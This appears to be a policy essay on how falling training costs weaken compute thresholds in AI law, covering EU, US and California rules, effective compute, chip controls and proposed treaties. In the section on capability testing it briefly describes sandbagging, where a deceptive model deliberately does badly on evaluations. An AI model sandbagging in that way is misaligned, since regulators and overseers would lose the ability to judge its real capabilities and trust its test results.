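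Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. Specialised models are the exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Such a model would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP no matter how slowly training methods improved.

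For general-purpose models, the analysis suggests that a regulator will usually see a new capability above the threshold before anyone can reproduce it below. How much warning the regulator gets depends on how far above the threshold the capability first appears and how quickly the compute needed to reproduce it falls. If a capability first requires 10²⁶ FLOP, that requirement will reach 10²⁵ in 2.1 years if it falls threefold a year, or in ten months if it falls 16-fold a year.

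### How many models cross the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) offers a partial test of whether developers use their savings for larger training runs. The first model in its data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. President Biden's executive order, which set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, had ended a month earlier, so by Epoch AI's estimates no model released while the order was in force exceeded the threshold.

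Epoch AI projected the numbers from there under three scenarios. The median scenario continues past trends, the conservative one assumes investment levels off, and the aggressive one assumes a boom shared by many developers.

| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

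*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. If Epoch AI's median count grew at a steady rate between 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 by then, so the two forecasts roughly agree. Both date from the first half of 2025.

They are also likely to be too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because Epoch AI includes only notable models, meaning those that set records, attract many citations or matter in some other way. It knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. It also counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

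Nearly all the growth comes from larger budgets. In the median scenario, the compute used by the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, the largest run five years later would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Only about 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Most of the models above 10²⁶ FLOP by then would be far from the frontier.

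Cheaper computation also lets smaller companies reach a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million, assuming a fairly low rental price. They cite price-performance doubling every 2.1 years, which would cut that cost to $1.75 million in a little over four years. Cheaper chips don't change the capability of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, but more startups and academic groups can afford to train one.

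The inputs to Epoch AI's model describe money, chips, the length of training runs and the number of models at each scale, but not algorithmic efficiency. The projection therefore supports the claim that developers will keep training larger models, as we would expect from the performance effect, but it can't show how many capable models will fall just below the compute threshold.

A fixed threshold can cover too many models and miss important ones at the same time. Suppose methods improve threefold a year for three years. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, would then perform as well as one that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model below the threshold could outperform every model the threshold was meant to cover. Meanwhile, dozens of companies would have models above the threshold,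 including some that nobody still considers advanced.

### Open weights

The access effect is based on the assumption that a developer has to train a model to use it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without paying to train it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on only a few. The weights of the leading open models fill about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy and, once public, practically impossible to recall.

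The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, often used to measure how fast capabilities spread, is an ambiguous measure of how well a compute threshold works. It depends on which companies publish their models and how much they spend, as well as on efficiency. If a company publishes a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the lag shrinks, but the threshold has still worked as intended because the company had to evaluate the model and report on it first. Only an open model trained with less compute than the threshold shows that developers can reach the capability without being subject to those requirements.

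Hooker's data suggest that small open models have improved quickly. Among models of up to 13 billion parameters on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, the best daily scores rose from an average of 38.6% to 77.2% over two years, ending in 2024.

But training compute depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters, so limiting parameters doesn't limit compute. A 13-billion-parameter model takes 7.8 × 10²² FLOP to train on 1 trillion tokens and ten times as much on 10 trillion. Developers were training small models on more and more text during this period, so part of the improvement came from extra compute rather than greater efficiency.

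### Is compute a good enough stand-in?

The same problem affects Hooker's best-known examples. She points out that Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM (176 billion), and that several much smaller models beat Falcon (180 billion). These comparisons show that parameter count is a poor guide to capability, but they show less about compute. By the 6ND estimate, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than training a 176-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. A law based on training compute could therefore rank such a pair correctly even though ranking them by parameter count would reverse the order.

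Hooker's other arguments are harder to answer. A threshold treats two models trained with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but lawmakers care about particular capabilities, and many of those improve erratically as models grow. Writing code is one of the few that have improved predictably over a wide range of compute. Hooker says that no government has explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and she doubts that current science could justify any particular number.

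Her example of what can go wrong is the Biden order's separate threshold for biology, which applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that many but did not appear much more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set, and the model might still be good at biology.

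Hooker contrasts a fixed compute threshold with blood alcohol limits, which can stay the same for decades because what they measure hardly changes. The relation between compute and performance changes every year, so she expects any fixed threshold to end up at the wrong level.

Computation after training adds to the difficulty. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if users let it compute for longer on each problem. According to the paper, however, GPT-4 probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation without much more research.

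But smaller gains still matter. In a review, Anson Ho credits early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain. Combined with two years of threefold progress each year, that would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10²⁵ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³, at least on the tasks where reasoning helps most.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. But they argue that Hooker overlooks the purpose of a threshold. In their scheme, a developer that crosses it must notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results then determine most of the safeguards. They argue that a crude measure is good enough to decide which models to examine, provided that it is cheap, hard to manipulate and available before training starts. Evaluations meet none of those conditions, since a company can run them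 only once it has a model to test and may choose the ones that make the model look good.

I find this reply convincing for models that a threshold covers needlessly. If an evaluation shows that a model is harmless, the regulator can lift the extra duties, and the mistake has only wasted some time and money. The reply is much weaker for models that a threshold misses, because nobody has to evaluate them and so no later stage can correct the error. Errors of this kind become more common as training becomes more efficient.

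The EU has a partial safeguard, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* observes that without a designation, the developer judges for itself whether the model is safe to release. Because the threshold would not flag the model, the Commission would also have to learn of its capabilities some other way, probably after release.

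### The newest models or a fixed danger

How much these missed models matter depends on the threshold's purpose. Some thresholds are meant to cover the newest and most capable models, because nobody yet understands their abilities. Others are meant to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as give substantial help in making a biological weapon. Efficiency reduces the effectiveness of the second kind far more.

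If the aim is to cover the newest models, the performance effect helps the regulator. The leading developers combine better methods with larger budgets, so their models stay above the threshold. Transformer makes this case, arguing that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

The rule has become less exact since then. GPT-5, for example, used roughly a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. But a gap of that size is a problem only for a threshold set close to the largest runs, and a threshold ten or more times lower would still cover both models. Such a threshold could fail if a new method let a small company train a leading model with hundreds of times less compute, but the measured savings from growth and looping are far smaller.

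A threshold meant for the newest models becomes too low instead. Heim and Koessler interpret the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities as referring to the most advanced models at any given time. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was at the bottom of the range they gave for the 2024 frontier. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, that range rose 16-fold in two years, to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the threshold is now well below it. It still covers every model it was meant to cover, but also many others.

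Barnett considers an international agreement under which states would ban training above a certain amount of compute, to prevent anyone from creating a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a ban works only if every model trainable below the limit is safe. When better methods make it possible to train a dangerous model with less compute, states have to lower the limit. The highest estimate Barnett cites is that the compute needed falls 60-fold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall below 10²³ within 14 months.

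Lowering the threshold isn't enough, because inspectors also have to find the chips. Under the European Commission's assumptions about speed and utilization, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,600 Nvidia H100s three months. If compute needs fall threefold a year, reaching the same capability in three months would take about 290 chips after two years and 32 after four. A state can't easily hide 2,600 of these chips in one place, but 32 would fit in a small room. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if methods improve until a single consumer chip is enough. He considers that loss of control almost impossible to reverse, since researchers would still know the published methods.

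Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise accept that compute gives governments less control as algorithms and chips improve. They say the size of the loss depends on whether absolute or relative capabilities matter. In algorithmic trading, a model is valuable because it is better than its rivals, so last year's best model soon loses most of its importance, whereas a recipe for a pathogen works just as well when other people have better models.

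Cyberattacks are an intermediate case. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A given level of hacking ability would then become less dangerous over time, so the compute threshold for it could stay the same. This is why Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall.

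That limit is likely to be reached in biology, where a somewhat weaker model might design a toxic agent that even a very capable model can't find a cure for. A threshold in biology would have to fall about as fast as training methods improve.

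## How could compute governance adapt to falling training costs?

A regulator who wants to adjust a compute threshold for better training methods must first decide whether to lower or raise it. Reaching a given capability takes fewer operations each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more small developers can also afford to train a capable model each year, and raising the threshold would spare them the paperwork.

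The table tracks three rules over four years, on the assumption that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP initially costs $7 million, compute needs fall threefold a year, and a dollar buys 30% more operations each year.

| Rule | Threshold after four years | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compute the same capability took at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower it threefold a year | 1.2 × 10²³ | $30,000 | 10²⁵ |
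| Leave it alone | 10²⁵ | $2.5 million | 8.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Raise it fourfold a year | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | $630 million | 2.1 × 10²⁹ |

Lowering the compute threshold keeps it tied to the same capability, but the duties then apply to anyone with $30,000 to spend, including university groups. Raising the threshold fourfold a year, roughly as fast as the largest training runs grow, keeps the list of covered companies short but exempts models far more capable than any that existed when the law was passed.

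### Who changes the number

The EU set a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the European Commission can amend. Article 51 of the AI Act gives algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change it. Heim and Koessler suspect that the second reason rests on a misunderstanding, because more efficient chips let more developers afford a run of that size but don't change the model it produces. The Act doesn't mention a better understanding of which models are dangerous, which Heim and Koessler consider the most important reason to change the threshold. They recommend that regulators review thresholds at least every couple of months.

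Few agencies work at that speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review their rules when a law set a definite interval for reviews. It suggests that Congress could let an agency issue a new threshold first and take public comments afterwards.

Some critics of the EU's compute threshold want it to be higher. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically.

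### A threshold tied to the largest model

A regulator could avoid repeatedly amending the compute threshold by defining it relative to the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a version in which the regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter and covers any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold for that quarter would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

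The paper also considers a narrower band of half an order of magnitude, which would cover only models trained with at least a third of the leader's compute. That band would have excluded GPT-5, which used about a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

This rule needs no estimate of algorithmic progress, and it suits a law aimed at the newest models. But the regulator has to know how much compute the largest model used, which companies often keep secret, and one enormous run could immediately release most other developers from their duties. The rule also doesn't help against a fixed danger, because it behaves like the last row of the table. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold.

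### Counting efficiency as well as operations

Effective compute is the amount of compute needed to match a model's performance using the methods available at some reference date. It adjusts FLOP for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation, so a law could set its threshold at, say, 10²⁵ FLOP "at 2023 efficiency".

Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference date. If methods improve threefold a year, the effective compute is nine times as large, or 2.7 × 10²⁵, and the model is covered. At the low estimate of 1.6-fold a year, it is 7.7 × 10²⁴ and the model isn't covered. At 16-fold a year, it is 7.7 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered. The published estimates of progress vary too much to determine whether this developer has any duties.

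A single yearly index would also treat all developers alike, whether or not they use the better methods. Regulators could instead measure each model's compute multiplier relative to the standard recipe. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a grown model with a multiplier of 1.55, the model's effective compute would be 1.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Measuring that multiplier raises all the problems of testing a training method fairly. Researchers who promote a new method gain from a badly tuned baseline, which raises the multiplier, whereas a developer trying to stay below a threshold would tune the baseline as well as it could to lower it. The multiplier also depends on how performance is measured. Chen and colleagues' largest grown model had an estimated multiplier of 1.8 by loss but 2.5 to 3.5 by benchmark score. Officials would also have to agree whether to test a model before or after fine-tuning,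 and with which prompts.

Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise against using it in regulation for now. Outsiders can't easily verify the figure, developers can't know it reliably before training, and publishing it could reveal how good a company's methods are. Heim and Koessler think it suits companies' internal safety policies better, since a company has the data to calculate it.

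### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A law could apply its duties to any model that tests show has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Cheaper training wouldn't make this rule outdated, because the tests measure what the model can do, not how the developer made it.

Model capabilities are hard to test. Passing a test shows that a model has a capability, but a model that has it may still fail if the testers use the wrong prompts. A company could also deliberately make its model do badly, or a deceptive model might do so by itself. Researchers call both sandbagging. Thorough tests are expensive, and there is no standard set of them.

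Tests also come after training, so duties that begin only when a model fails a test can't require the developer to protect the weights during training. The delay also defeats the purpose of a ban, because the model already exists by then, and Barnett notes that nobody has a way to prove that every copy of a trained model has been deleted.

Most authors who favor capability tests therefore want to use training compute to determine which developers must run them. The compute threshold must still be low enough to catch efficiently trained models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests a safety buffer, because later improvements to a finished model can be worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. With a tenfold buffer, a regulator worried about models at 10²⁵ FLOP would require tests from 10²⁴ FLOP. More developers would have to pay for tests, but only those with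 worrying results would face the heavier duties.

### Revenue, spending and users

Regulation can also depend on the company, as with the revenue test in California's SB 53. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if that compute cost over $100 million.

A spending condition protects small developers as chips get cheaper, but it weakens the rule over time because the same budget buys more compute. At $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If FLOP per dollar rises 30% a year, it buys 4.1 × 10²⁶ after four years. Better methods also get more capability from each operation, so a regulator concerned with a fixed danger would want the compute threshold to fall rather than rise.

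A test based on a developer's revenue stays stable as training costs fall, because revenue is not directly connected to them. It works well if the danger is likely to come from large companies, but it misses well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell and small firms that train dangerous models cheaply.

The number of users is a better guide than training compute to how much damage a faulty model could do. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can consider this number when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, and the Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users. But a developer doesn't know the number before release, and a model can be stolen and misused before it has any users.

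### Controls on chips

Governments can also regulate the hardware, most notably through export controls, which are the most developed example. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, along with some of the equipment for making them. Ansari points out that such controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting chips elsewhere, abilities the controls themselves don't provide.

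As training methods improve, a country can do more each year with the chips it already has. Export controls can still keep it behind rivals that have more chips and equally good methods, but they only delay when it reaches any given capability.

Cloud reporting relies on the companies that rent out chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set reporting rules for computing clusters with fast internal networks that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over two days at 50% utilization. The order also required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order before they took effect.

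Cloud companies already have much of the data for such reporting because they bill by the chip-hour. Ansari cites research in which software recognized AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. A customer can also split a run among several providers, which is easier for smaller runs.

On-chip mechanisms would build the monitoring into the hardware. One design puts as many as 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, and each block stops the chip from working once an authorized allowance of operations runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them.

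Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will have fallen by a factor of 420 to 6,600 by then. An on-chip meter designed around today's large runs could therefore come into use too late to control the capabilities it was meant for.

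Barnett proposes two simpler interim steps. New chips would work only if they reported their location, and governments would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, though these buyers could still rent computing power from large data centres. These steps would keep most chips where inspectors can find them.

All of these controls depend to some degree on dangerous training continuing to require a lot of compute. Power monitoring and cloud reporting would fail first, since a small cluster doesn't stand out. Chip tracking would last longer, but it becomes impractical once a few chips are enough. A secure meter could in principle count operations even on a single chip, but only if the chip contains the meter.

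As training needs less compute, the safety margin in a compute limit can shrink quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². Any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. By their calculation, 16 of these chips need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret training at that scale impractical. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, after two years the same capability would take 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which the 16 chips could supply in about 81 days.

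The treaty's inspectors could lower the limit to 8 chips, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Researchers need compute to invent and test better methods, so limiting compute might also slow the progress that undermines thresholds. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. He also estimated the speed of the hardware.

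| Innovation | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed (10¹² operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW optimizer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide training among chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations, often because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no full training run to test. But some of these, like ZeRO, needed many chips at once.

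Barnett then found that about half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict limit of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, around 10²¹ FLOP. About half would also have been possible on hardware no faster than eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries.

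The estimates could be too low, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, or too high, because researchers with less compute would use it more carefully. The total operations required are also rising about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that need hardly any compute, will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a limit near that level could start to restrict this research.

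A more basic problem is that the count weights every innovation equally, though half of the innovations may account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the measured gains to two changes whose value grows with scale. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds that industry researchers often see promising small-scale ideas fail in larger models.

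The transformer shows why these findings are compatible. It is the clearest example of a change whose advantage grows with scale, yet its original experiments used some of the least compute in Barnett's table. A strict compute limit wouldn't have prevented its invention, but it would have made it harder to discover how large the advantage became and to distinguish the transformer from ideas that stop working in larger models.

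Model growth similarly began with small experiments on BERT, but the test that showed a 35% saving at 7 billion parameters needed a baseline that used about 12 times the training compute allowed by the GPT-2 limit. Under that limit, researchers would still have had the method, but not the strongest evidence for it.

### Restricting efficiency research

If limits on compute don't stop methods from improving, a government that wants a lasting ban would have to restrict the research directly. Scher and colleagues propose this as part of a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would outlaw research that advances general AI capabilities or makes compliance harder to verify. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could use only approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would count as evidence of prohibited research. A new growth operator would probably fall under that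 rule.

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors would otherwise have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at once. Inspectors might have little warning of another such jump.

Verification would be hard. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, the size that was enough for about half of Barnett's innovations. Most of the 28 measures he lists therefore focus on people and organizations. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors stationed inside AI companies, and automated review of the companies' code. He estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. His guess, which he calls speculative, is that a criminal ban would cut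 research on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That guess would also mean much less if AI systems took over the research, since they are easy to copy and harder to detect than people.

The proposal has obvious drawbacks, many of which its supporters acknowledge. Restrictions would delay useful applications as well as dangerous ones, and a government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect their work. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. Their reply depends on their belief that superintelligence may arrive soon and would probably be catastrophic. Someone who doubts either claim has little reason to accept a ban on making training cheaper, since cheaper training also helps universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues concede that no government currently has the political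 will for such a treaty.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have so far kept to fixed thresholds. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU's July amendments left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated since the amendments, describes the law as regulating these models according to their capabilities, but in practice 10²⁵ FLOP remains the main test. California has added its revenue condition, and Britain relies on voluntary testing by its AI Security Institute. None of them has adopted effective compute or a threshold that moves with the largest model.

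Enforcement has changed more than the thresholds. According to National Law Review, the amendments strengthened the EU AI Office's powers to investigate companies, demand information and carry out inspections, with penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing violations. Ansari observed in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them. An office that can demand cloud billing records could check at least the number of chip-hours.
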